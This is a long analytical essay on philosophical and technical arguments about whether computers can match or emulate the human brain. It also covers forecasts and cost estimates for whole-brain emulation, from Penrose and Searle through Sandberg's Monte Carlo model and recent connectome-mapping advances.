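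If the argument is right, digital computers cannot emulate a brain, even in principle. It does not rule out a machine built from living tissue or some other continuous material. Nicolelis also drew conclusions about what computers could do, telling Miles that text they composed would contain no metaphors, second meanings or irony. Language models now produce all three, so that prediction has failed.

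### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

Penrose tries to show that one particular human ability, mathematical insight, goes beyond any algorithm. He relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Take any consistent set of axioms and rules that a computer could check and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a true statement of arithmetic that those axioms and rules cannot prove. The philosopher John Lucas used the theorem against mechanical accounts of the mind in 1961, and Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline:

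1. Suppose an algorithm *F* captures every method by which mathematicians can establish truths of arithmetic.
2. If *F* is sound, meaning that it never yields a falsehood, Gödel's method produces a true statement *G* that *F* cannot establish.
3. Mathematicians who follow Gödel's reasoning can see that *G* is true.
4. Mathematicians can therefore do something that *F* cannot, which contradicts premise 1, so no such algorithm exists.
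5. Since brains produce mathematical insight, they must use physical processes that no algorithm can capture.

Most critics attack premise 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *G* is true if *F* is consistent, and *F* can prove that too. To conclude that *G* is true, mathematicians would have to know that *F* is consistent, and it is hard to see how they could if *F* were a program as complicated as a brain. Mathematicians are also fallible. Gottlob Frege, for example, published axioms for arithmetic that contradicted one another. Turing had considered a version of the argument in 1950 and replied that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of the same limits.

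Penrose answers that mathematicians can recognise and correct their mistakes, so the standards they work to may be sound even when an individual's reasoning is not. He also finds it implausible that people evolved an algorithm for mathematics whose soundness they could never verify. But an algorithm that worked well enough could have evolved without being verifiable or even perfectly sound.

For step 5, Penrose needs physics that nobody has yet discovered, because an ordinary computer can calculate what standard quantum mechanics predicts, though often far too slowly to be useful. He looks for it in a future theory of quantum gravity, with effects in microtubules, which are tiny protein tubes inside cells. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the relevant quantum states in microtubules would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while a neuron takes about 10⁻³ seconds to fire. Penrose's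 collaborator Stuart Hameroff and colleagues disputed Tegmark's assumptions and calculated that the states could last up to about 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still less time than a neuron takes to fire.

If Penrose is right, a computer cannot emulate a brain even in principle, though a device that used the same undiscovered physics as the brain might. The new theorems that AI systems now prove do not refute him, because each proof stays within some formal system and his claim is about truths that the system cannot prove. But these proofs do suggest that a machine could do much of a mathematician's work without the insight he describes.

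### Searle on understanding and Dreyfus on skill

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, was willing to suppose that a computer could behave exactly like a person. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) he pictured himself answering letters in Chinese, which he could not read, by looking up the shapes of the characters in an English rulebook and copying out whatever shapes it prescribed. With a good enough rulebook his correspondents would think they were writing to a fluent reader, yet he would understand none of it. He later set out the argument in steps:

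1. A program consists of rules for handling symbols according to their form.
2. The thoughts in a mind have meaning.
3. Rules about form are not enough to give symbols meaning.
4. Running a program is therefore not enough to produce a mind.

The usual reply is that Searle acts as a computer's processor, and that the understanding might belong to the whole system of man, rulebook and paper. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, and would then contain the whole system but still understand no Chinese. His critics respond that the memorised rules might support a second mind whose understanding he does not share. Observation cannot settle this, because both sides expect the same written replies.

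Turing answered a similar objection in 1950, from people who said that a machine could not think unless it felt. He pointed out that the only way to be certain that a machine feels is to be that machine, and that the same is true of other people, whom we politely assume to be thinking. This is a good reason not to apply a stricter test to machines than to people, but it does not show that a machine that passes is conscious. Turing agreed that consciousness was mysterious, but thought people could find out whether machines behave intelligently without solving the mystery first.

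Searle denied that running the right program would be enough to make a machine think. His argument does not count against human-level machines, and he did not rule out a conscious artificial brain. He thought brains were machines of a kind, and that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think.

Dreyfus did make an argument about ability. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he maintained, in essence, that:

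1. Skilled people rely on know-how that they cannot express as facts and rules.
2. A computer can use only what someone has expressed as facts and rules.
3. Computers therefore cannot match skilled people.

A cyclist who stays upright but can't explain how has this kind of know-how. According to Landgrebe and Smith in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Dreyfus saw the logical statement of a thought as the end product of a tiny fraction of mental activity.

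Premise 2 was a fair description of most AI in 1972, but it is not true of a neural network that learns from examples. Nobody writes down the network's know-how, and its designers often cannot say what it has learned. Turing also anticipated part of this when he distinguished rules of conduct, such as "stop at red lights", from laws of behaviour, which describe how a body responds. People may have no complete set of rules of conduct and still behave according to laws that a machine could imitate.

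Dreyfus did not change his mind. He argued in the 1992 edition that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs, bodies and upbringing. This prediction about ability becomes harder to defend each time a system without a body learns another human skill. His original argument was aimed at programming a computer with explicit rules, and it still holds against that method.

### Living matter and the replacement of neurons

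The neuroscientist Anil Seth has a newer reason for doubting that computers could be conscious. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, links consciousness to life. His argument amounts to this:

1. We should not assume that computation is enough for consciousness.
2. Consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms.
3. AI on its current path is not producing living things.
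4. Conscious AI is therefore unlikely on that path, though it becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

Seth does not quite say "never". Alex O'Connor's item about his views is titled *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, but in the line it quotes, Seth says only that consciousness is "more likely a property of life than of computation". Seth told Nautilus that he did not think simulating a brain on present computers was the same as creating a conscious system, and added, "But I might be wrong."

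Sceptics often argue that a simulated brain would not be conscious, just as a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet. One reply, in the LessWrong discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, is that a simulated calculator really does add. The hurricane comparison therefore helps only someone who already thinks consciousness is more like rain than like arithmetic. Kleiner's *Defining Biological Naturalism* raises a different difficulty, which is that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. If so, engineers could give them to a machine that was not alive.

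The best-known argument on the other side imagines replacing a brain one neuron at a time. Chalmers has given the most careful version:

1. A chip could replace a neuron and affect the cells around it just as the neuron did.
2. If surgeons replaced every neuron in this way, the person would behave normally throughout and would keep reporting the same experiences.
3. If the finished silicon brain were not conscious, consciousness must have vanished with a single neuron, or faded while the person went on insisting that nothing had changed.
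4. Neither is believable, so the silicon brain would be conscious.

Searle was willing to believe that consciousness could fade as chips replaced parts of the brain. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he imagined a patient who goes blind during the process but hears their own voice say, outside their control, that they can see perfectly well. Chalmers would ask where the patient's horrified thoughts could be taking place, since the parts of the brain still interact exactly as before.

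Defenders of Seth's view can instead reject step 1, for a reason Alex O'Connor gives. Some neurons interact with the body's metabolism, so a complete simulation of the brain would have to simulate metabolism too. A chip that only passed on electrical pulses would leave out this interaction. The objection makes step 1 much harder to meet, but a replacement would still need to reproduce only the neuron's effects on its surroundings, including the chemical ones. If only something with its own metabolism could do that, the patient would end up with an artificial living brain, and the experiment would no longer count against Seth.

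The dispute matters for forecasts of conscious machines, like those Caviola and Saad collected, but not for forecasts of machines that can do most jobs.

### Learning human behaviour from examples

Nicolelis and Penrose do not accept that thinking may be a form of computation. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) does, but argues that engineers cannot find the right program by training machines on data, because the search would take too long.

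They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect examples of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. A string of *n* binary digits describes each situation *s*. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of those that a person might show in situation *s*. Ingenia must find a program *A*, no longer than a fixed limit, for which

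Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, the fraction is 1%, and *A* has to do better than that by the margin *ε*(*n*). This margin can be tiny, and it may shrink as situations become more complex, provided it stays above 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. Ingenia may also fail on most attempts, as long as the chance of success is not negligible.

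The proof works by contradiction:

1. Computer scientists already know of an intractable problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. It provides examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers, and a promise that either some short, fast program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which.
2. Suppose there were a fast method for solving Ingenia's problem.
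3. Someone could run the method repeatedly on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If one of them clearly beat guessing, a perfect program must exist. If none did, it almost certainly would not.
4. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts step 1, so no fast method exists.

"Intractable" means that the time required eventually outgrows every fixed power of *n*. The claim of intractability rests on the standard assumption that a large family of hard problems has no fast solution. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and they call such systems "decoys". This is the "too hard in practice" kind of "never", since they do not say that such a mind is impossible in principle.

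The theorem is also about learning from behaviour. Someone emulating a brain would start with a scan, which gives direct information about the mechanism. Ingenia's problem includes no such information.

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the error is in step 3. A method that can learn human behaviour might not be able to learn the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance, which may have nothing to do with people. The proof requires a method that can handle every pattern of data a fast program can generate. Human behaviour is only one such pattern, and it has a lot of structure. A chess player's moves, for example, obey the rules of chess.

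Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a large image collection. The mathematics stays the same, yet neural networks had learned to label those photographs well by 2012. The same proof would also show that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. In Guerzhoy's view, van Rooij and colleagues have proved only that no fast method can learn everything, which theorists had known for decades.

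One could try to repair the proof by showing that human behaviour itself is hard to learn, but this would require a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. One might instead look for some part of human behaviour that is unlearnable, such as messages that people encrypt with a secret random key, but a machine does not need to guess those to be human-like. A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learning system that make some patterns easier for it to find. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that a machine can learn to behave like a person.

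Children learn to behave like people from a few years of experience, which is some reason to think that a suitable inductive bias exists. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce it, so engineers may not find an equivalent quickly.

According to Guerzhoy, the paper and its first author treat it as important that the proof covers only data that a fast program can generate. He replies that this still includes much data unrelated to people, such as the output of functions that cryptographers design to be unlearnable. Van Rooij and colleagues respond to the apparent success of AI by saying that anyone who finds a system very human-like has not tested it critically enough.

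That answer is hard to sustain because the theorem sets a very low bar, and language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could respond that the theorem describes how difficulty grows with *n*, so success at one level of complexity does not guarantee success at the next. That is true, but for the same reason the theorem cannot show that the situations people face are already too complex.

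### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, make the broadest claim. "Not by 2025, not ever" was how the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) summed it up. Saba (2022), in a review also titled *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, called their book "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI". Landgrebe and Smith think engineers will never match even the general intelligence of a crow. In simplified form, they argue:

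1. A human-level machine would need intelligence at least comparable to a person's.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. A human-level machine is therefore impossible.

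They define a complex system as one with parts and interactions that change over time, energy flowing through it, behaviour that depends on its surroundings, and no fixed set of possible states. Such a system is also non-ergodic, which means roughly that an average over many cases does not tell you what happens to one case over time.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a coin toss multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and a win followed by a loss multiplies their money by 0.9. After 100 rounds, players who began with £1 would have about £131 on average, because a few would have won enormous sums, while the typical player would have half a penny.

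Machine learning relies on averages too. During training, a system adjusts itself to reduce its average error on a set of examples, and that average is a good guide to later performance only if later cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life never meets this condition, because people keep creating new situations. But a non-ergodic process can still be modelled exactly, as the figures above show for the gamble. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is much simpler than a real complex system, so their case also depends on the other features of such systems.

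Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, questions several of the premises. Many AI researchers want a machine that does what people do, whether or not it works the same way, so premise 2 is false of their goal. Landgrebe and Smith discuss alternatives to emulation in their book and reject them. Premise 3 sets a standard that people do not meet themselves. Human drivers do not predict traffic perfectly, and a self-driving car could be useful if it had fewer serious accidents than they do. Human intelligence also covers a range, and a machine would only have to fall somewhere within it.

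Rapaport objects mainly to premise 4. Landgrebe and Smith argue that no *known* kind of mathematics can model complex systems well enough, and he says this shows only that the task is impossible in practice with current methods. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the necessary advance would be more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and that nobody has proposed anything of the kind. They compare a human-level machine to a perpetual motion machine. But a well-tested law of physics forbids perpetual motion, and they have no comparable law or theorem against modelling a brain.

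Landgrebe and Smith's more recent paper comes closer to Rapaport's position. They say they do not consider a complex system's behaviour uncomputable once someone knows its equations and starting state, but they claim that nobody can obtain these for a brain, with its roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. That is a problem of measurement and modelling, and its size depends on how much detail an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard does not require tracking every particle.

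They add that even an exact simulation of a brain would follow only one path through an open-ended world and would not predict that world. The same is true of a living person, so an emulation would be good enough if it coped with surprises as well as the original did.

### What each argument would rule out

| Argument | What it would rule out | Kind of "never" |
|---|---|---|
| Nicolelis and Cicurel | Brain emulation on digital computers | Impossible in principle |
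| Penrose | Brain emulation on any computer | Impossible in principle |
| Searle | Understanding that comes from running a program | Impossible in principle |
| Dreyfus | Human skill in machines that follow explicit rules | Not by this method |
| Seth | Consciousness in machines unlike living things | Unlikely by this route |
| van Rooij and colleagues | Human-like behaviour learned from examples | Too hard in practice |
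| Landgrebe and Smith | Brain emulation and human-level machines | Mathematically impossible, they say; too hard in practice, on Rapaport's reading |

Searle's and Seth's arguments are only about consciousness, so no achievement of AI can refute them. Dreyfus, van Rooij and colleagues, and Landgrebe and Smith make claims about ability, which have to be judged against what AI could do by December 2026. AI agents were by then often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day.

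Landgrebe and Smith do address that record, and argue that test scores exaggerate it. They cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading systems scored nearly 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting results on the test, partly because several companies' models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. When a newer test built partly from private code was released, leading models scored about 23% on it, though Landgrebe and Smith note that its tasks were also harder.

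The audit helps Landgrebe and Smith less than it first appears to. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions, which make scores too low. Landgrebe and Smith also concede that language models are very effective in software engineering when people review their output carefully. An argument that artificial general intelligence is impossible can still be right if so, but it is then little help in predicting how much human work machines will take over.

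Only the arguments from non-computability, and Landgrebe and Smith's argument if we take "impossible" literally, would rule out brain emulation even in principle. Each relies on a premise that its defenders have not established. But nobody has proved the opposite claim, that a computer can simulate any physical system, so a forecaster has reason to give "never" some probability on these grounds, but not to treat it as settled.

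## The case that it will be done within decades

People who expect an artificial brain within decades usually assume that a computer can run one, and argue about how long the work will take. The simplest arguments are based only on the price of computing. More careful ones also include the time needed to scan a brain and learn how its cells work.

### Reading a date off the computing trend

The simple version has three steps: estimate how much computing a brain does, extend the trend in what a given sum of money will buy, and find the year in which the two meet. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, started from 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and assumed that every connection performs 200 calculations a second:

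10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

He then plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by their speed per $1,000. That speed had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. Because the growth was itself speeding up, he fitted a curve that steepens over time. In year *y*, $1,000 buys

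10^(6 × 3.4^((*y* − 1900)/100) − 11) calculations per second.

The curve reaches 2 × 10¹⁶ around 2023, but Kurzweil did not forecast a thinking machine for that year because he called the hardware "necessary but not sufficient". His eventual target was a human-level machine, and he expected its software to come largely from scanning brains and copying their design principles.

The 200 calculations and the 1,000 connections are both open to dispute, but Kurzweil replied that even a large error in either figure moves the date by only a few years. Fortune reported that he liked to tell audiences that doubling every year means multiplying by 1,000 in ten years. If a brain needs a thousand times more computing than he estimated, his formula gives 2032 instead of 2023, and if it needs a million times more, the formula gives 2040.

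This reply works only if growth stays that fast. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and a new kind of hardware, such as three-dimensional circuits, to take over, as transistors had from vacuum tubes. The parts of a computer also improve at different speeds. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years over recent decades, the peak speed of processors has tripled, while the rate at which chips can read their memory has grown 1.6-fold and the rate at which they can exchange data 1.4-fold. The table shows how long a thousandfold improvement takes at each pace. The comparison is only approximate, because the last three rows are about speed and Kurzweil's curve is about price.

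| Pace of improvement | Years for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil's curve, starting in 2023 | 8 to 9 |
| Doubling every year | 10 |
| Peak processor speed | 13 |
| Reading from memory | 29 |
| Exchanging data between chips | 41 |

The slow rows matter because a simulated brain has to pass signals among billions of cells. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 GPUs, the chips that also run most AI. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, reports that the model ran at 1/120 of natural speed. The chips spent much of the time waiting for messages from one another. The team had also cut the number of synapses to an average of 600 per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number, and guessed the wiring from an MRI scan.

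### How much detail a brain model needs

The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends on how much detail the model of each neuron includes. The simplest common model, leaky integrate-and-fire, tracks a single voltage, which rises with incoming signals and leaks away between them. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. The Izhikevich model adds a second variable for recovery after firing, so it can reproduce neurons that fire in bursts. The Hodgkin-Huxley model calculates the flows of sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane. More detailed versions divide the neuron into compartments, each with its own voltage, because signals in one branch of a real neuron can differ from those in another.

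The third column below comes from Zanichelli and colleagues. The last column multiplies it by 86 billion neurons and ignores synapses.

| Model | What it tracks | Operations per neuron per millisecond | Operations per second for all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | One voltage | 4 to 40 | 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Izhikevich | Voltage and recovery | 10 to 40, or up to thousands for high accuracy | 10¹⁵ to over 10¹⁷ |
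| Hodgkin-Huxley | Flows of sodium and potassium | A few hundred to over 1,000 | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, five compartments | The same flows in five parts of the cell | About five times as many | 10¹⁷ to 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Molecular dynamics | Individual atoms | Not practical | Not practical |

Synapses often take more computation to simulate than neurons do, so the true totals are higher. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest model neurons would take about 10¹⁹ operations a second, 500 times Kurzweil's figure, and would require 20,000 GPUs. Molecular dynamics isn't feasible even for one neuron, because current machines can simulate the atoms for a few microseconds at most, while many of the processes that matter take milliseconds or seconds.

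Nobody knows which row is right. In their 2008 study, Sandberg and Bostrom gave a range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on the level of detail. Kurzweil's curve reaches the low end in about 2020 and the high end in 2057. If computing instead improves at the pace of peak processor speed, the two ends are 63 years apart.

Computing power is no longer the obstacle to simulating a brain with the simpler models of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues compared a brain of integrate-and-fire neurons with one of five-compartment neurons, and found that a single modern GPU could simulate a fly's brain, a small cluster could simulate a mouse's, and a cluster like xAI's, with 100,000 GPUs, could come close to simulating a human's. Both models leave out long-term plasticity, so they could not form new memories.

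Other hardware might need less computation. Most simulations update every neuron and synapse about 10,000 times a second, whether or not anything has happened. Neuromorphic hardware usually computes only when a neuron fires, which could cut the computation by a few orders of magnitude. Intel's Hala Point, a neuromorphic system at Sandia National Laboratories, has 1.15 billion neurons, so about 75 of them would have as many neurons as a human brain. But Hala Point has only about 110 synapses per neuron, while a brain has thousands. Neuromorphic hardware also reduces computation less in large, densely connected networks where many neurons fire at once.

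### Sandberg's model

A trend in computing gives a date for one ingredient, and a brain emulation needs several. If three ingredients each had a 50% chance of being ready by 2050, and their chances were independent, the chance that all three would be ready by then would be only 12.5%. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, built a forecast that takes account of this. A Monte Carlo model draws random values for each uncertain quantity, works out the result, and repeats the process many times to see how the results spread. Each of Sandberg's 100,000 runs went through these steps:

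1. Draw a level of detail, centred on detailed electrical models of neurons, and look up the computing it requires.
2. Draw a budget for the computer between $1 million and $1 billion, with every tenfold range equally likely.
3. Draw a future path for the price of computing by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random resample of historical data. The year in which the budget buys enough computing is *T*(hardware). On some paths that year never comes.
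4. Draw a year within the next 30 in which serious work on whole-brain scanning begins.
5. Draw the time from then until scanning succeeds, from a bell curve with a mean of ten years and a standard deviation of ten. This gives *T*(scanning).
6. Draw the time from the same start until neuroscientists can turn a scan into a working model, with a standard deviation of 30 years. This gives *T*(neuroscience).

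The emulation arrives when the last ingredient does:

*T* = max(*T*(hardware), *T*(scanning), *T*(neuroscience)).

If hardware were ready in 2048, scanning in 2037 and neuroscience in 2055, for instance, that run would give 2055.

The median date for an emulation was 2064, with a quarter of the dates before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. Only 2.4% fell before 2040. But these figures exclude the 20% of runs in which computing never became cheap enough. If we count those runs as "never", the median moves to about 2072.

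Hardware arrived last in 56% of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. The assumption about computing prices also affects the date most among those that Sandberg varied:

| Assumption about computing | Median date, if it arrives | Runs that never get enough computing |
|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curve, main data | 2064 | 20% |
| S-shaped curve, older data | 2059 | 51% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | None, since the curve eventually passes any level |

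The second row has the earliest date but is the most pessimistic. More than half of its runs never produce an emulation, so its overall probability of an emulation never reaches 50%, and quoting only "2059" would make it look optimistic. The third row's date is late because a single exponential fitted to the whole record misses the faster growth after 2000.

Sandberg described the model as largely a combination of his own guesses, to be taken "with a great deal of salt". One guess is that neuroscientists will eventually learn to turn a scan into a working model. He left out the chance that they can't, because he saw no way to estimate it. The 20% therefore covers only one way emulation might never happen. A forecaster who gives some weight to Nicolelis's or Penrose's arguments has to account separately for the chance that they are right.

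In the model, how much warning people would get depends on which ingredient arrives last. If hardware comes last, researchers will probably have emulated smaller animals years earlier. If neuroscience comes last, a single breakthrough could lead to an emulation after decades of apparent stagnation, and by then there might be enough computing power to run many copies at once.

### The falling cost of a brain map

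Since 2014 the most striking progress has been in scanning. To map a brain's connections, researchers preserve it with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and use software to trace every neuron from slice to slice. The software sometimes splits one neuron or joins two together, so people have to proofread its work, which can take 40 hours for a single mouse neuron.

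According to Schons, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. At the time, Schons found the idea of emulating a human brain absurd. After a year of research and helping to lead the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Schons argued that, because of three advances, a mouse brain could be mapped in about five years for $100 million.

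Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that researchers can trace its neurons with an ordinary light microscope. These microscopes cannot separate points closer together than about 250 nanometres, but tracing neurons requires a resolution of 10 to 20. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, loosen its proteins, and add water. If the gel swells twentyfold in each direction, points that were 12.5 nanometres apart end up 250 nanometres apart, far enough for the microscope to separate them. Researchers can also stain the tissue to show which receptors and other molecules each synapse contains, information that electron microscopy mostly does not provide.

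The method is still slow. In a 2025 demonstration that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, a standard microscope imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in 6.5 hours. A whole mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, so one microscope would need about 370 years to image it, and finishing in five years would take about 75 microscopes running continuously. These microscopes are much cheaper than the best electron microscopes, and faster ones exist, so the slow speed is mainly a problem of money and engineering.

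Protein barcodes make the tracing easier. A virus carries genes for a set of marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes a random combination of them, which coloured antibodies reveal. Two fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same neuron, even if the slice between them is missing. With 25 markers there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, combinations. That is fewer than the neurons in a human brain, but a shared barcode causes confusion mainly when the neurons are close together or connected. Delivery is the harder problem, because viruses injected into the blood have reached only 5% to 20% of the brain's cells. In 2025 nobody could yet barcode a whole mammalian brain, though E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, was working on it.

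The third advance is automated proofreading. PATHFINDER, an AI system that Google Research released in 2025, assembles fragments into candidate neurons and then checks whether each has a plausible shape, based on training with thousands of neurons that people had verified. It made proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a step-change if the speedup also holds for other kinds of data.

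A rough calculation shows how much of the promised saving this would explain. Dividing Wellcome's $7–21 billion by 84 gives $83–250 million, and adding imaging at the 2023 price brings the total to about $280–550 million. Schons's essay elsewhere gives a similar figure for a first mouse map, in the "low hundreds of millions", if proofreading becomes almost fully automatic. The $100 million at the start of the essay therefore requires much cheaper imaging as well. The $7–21 billion starting figure is also uncertain, since the 2025 report gives a much lower cost for proofreading a mouse brain, "upwards of $1 billion". These discrepancies don't undermine the claim that costs have fallen a great deal, but the size of the fall does not look well established.

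Public plans allow more time than Schons's five years. The US National Institutes of Health began a programme in 2023 to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

### Schons's dates for an emulation

A map is only one part of an emulation. Schons expects an accurate emulation of a small brain, such as a fruit fly's or a young zebrafish's, within three to eight years (2029 to 2034). If that succeeds, a mouse brain would follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human brain by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these figures optimistic and says that the costs could be up to ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten more years and the human 20 to 50 more.

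With those margins, the projected date for a human brain emulation ranges from the late 2040s to the late 2090s. That range includes Sandberg's date of 2064 but not the median of 2125 from the 2024 survey of neuroscientists. Schons also expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, as Markram's team planned to do, so they would not have any particular person's memories. The surveyed neuroscientists were estimating when a stricter kind of emulation would arrive, which may explain part of the difference.

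The budget for a human emulation depends on prices continuing to fall. Schons estimates, by scaling up from the mouse, that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at current prices for microscopes and storage, more than the tens of billions allowed for the entire emulation. The cost per neuron would have to fall to one cent for a human connectome to cost around $1 billion. Proofreading one mouse neuron cost about $1,000 before the latest tools.

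### How much AI could speed things up

Schons's forecast might be too cautious if AI takes over much of the research. PATHFINDER already addresses what was the largest cost in Wellcome's budget, and AI could also design experiments, write simulation software and estimate properties of neurons that nobody has measured. At Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop*, Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years. He suggested that transformers, the neural networks behind modern language models, could learn the structure of the brain much as they had learned language. He also thought a scan of every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million. Three years later, Schons still described the first mouse map as a future project and estimated that a first human map would cost a thousand times McIntyre's figure.

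AI can shorten only the parts of a project that consist of thinking and computing. If laboratory work takes *L* years, analysis takes *A* years, and AI makes the analysis *s* times faster, the whole project takes

*L* + *A*/*s* years.

If a project needs eight years of laboratory work and twelve of analysis, speeding up the analysis tenfold cuts the total from 20 years to 9.2. A further tenfold speed-up of the analysis saves only about one more year.

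More equipment can shorten some laboratory steps. Wellcome's plan had 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and 100 could do the same imaging in one. Other steps are limited by the speed of chemistry or biology. Preparing and imaging a single section by expansion microscopy takes four to five days, neurons need days or weeks to make the proteins that an injected virus encodes, and breeding a line of animals with the right genes can take months or years. Schons adds that the pipeline has dozens of interdependent steps, so greatly speeding up one may not make the whole pipeline much faster.

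*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* also estimates that emulation could follow AGI within several years, but probably not within several months. It would take months to prepare, slice and scan a human brain, more months to test the method on mice, and more again to collect data on how the cells behave. Without AGI, the paper puts emulation decades away.

If that is right, anyone who expects human-level machines sooner should also expect brain emulation sooner. Someone who expects machines to outperform people at every task by 2042, the median in the latest AI Impacts survey, could reasonably expect emulation to become feasible in the later 2040s. Even then, an emulation would be built only if someone wanted one. The same analysis estimates that running one would take 10,000 to 40,000 of the chips used for AI in the mid-2020s and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, at a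 time when other machines could already do most human work.

### What a cheaper scan leaves out

The main objection to all these forecasts is that a scan shows where the neurons are and how they connect, but not how they behave or change. The neuroscientist David Linden argued that Kurzweil had confused collecting biological data with understanding it. He pointed out that the price of reading a genome has fallen exponentially, while our understanding of genetics has grown slowly.

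The gap is widest for plasticity, which a single scan cannot show. Modellers often use a rule that strengthens a synapse when the first neuron fires just before the second, and weakens it when the order is reversed. Simple versions of this rule fail to reproduce the changes seen when neurons fire in bursts or at different rates. Real changes can take hours or days and involve chains of chemical reactions that are hard to observe in living tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues say that researchers still largely cannot track the physical changes reliably. An emulation with the wrong rules might behave like the original for a few minutes, then learn the wrong things or fail to learn at all.

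Other parts of the brain are poorly understood too. Hundreds of signalling molecules called neuropeptides alter how neurons respond, often for much longer than an ordinary signal lasts. Renaud Jolivet, a neuroscientist at Maastricht University, told the Foresight workshop that simulations neglect the brain's non-neuronal cells, called glia, and that nobody has good computational models of what they contribute.

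Recording living brains would supply some of the missing knowledge, but the trend argument gives a much later date for this. By Schons's figures, researchers in the 1980s could record about five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 readings a second. They can now record a million cells 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second, so the rate has doubled about every 2.8 years. Recording every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion readings a second for a mouse and 17 trillion for a human. If the doubling continued from 2026, researchers could record a whole mouse brain at that rate in the early 2050s and a human brain around 2080. Even these dates may be too early, since current optical methods reach little more than a millimetre into the brain, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through.

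Even complete recordings might not be enough, because many different settings of a model can produce the same activity. To tell them apart, researchers have to switch particular neurons on or off and see how the others respond.

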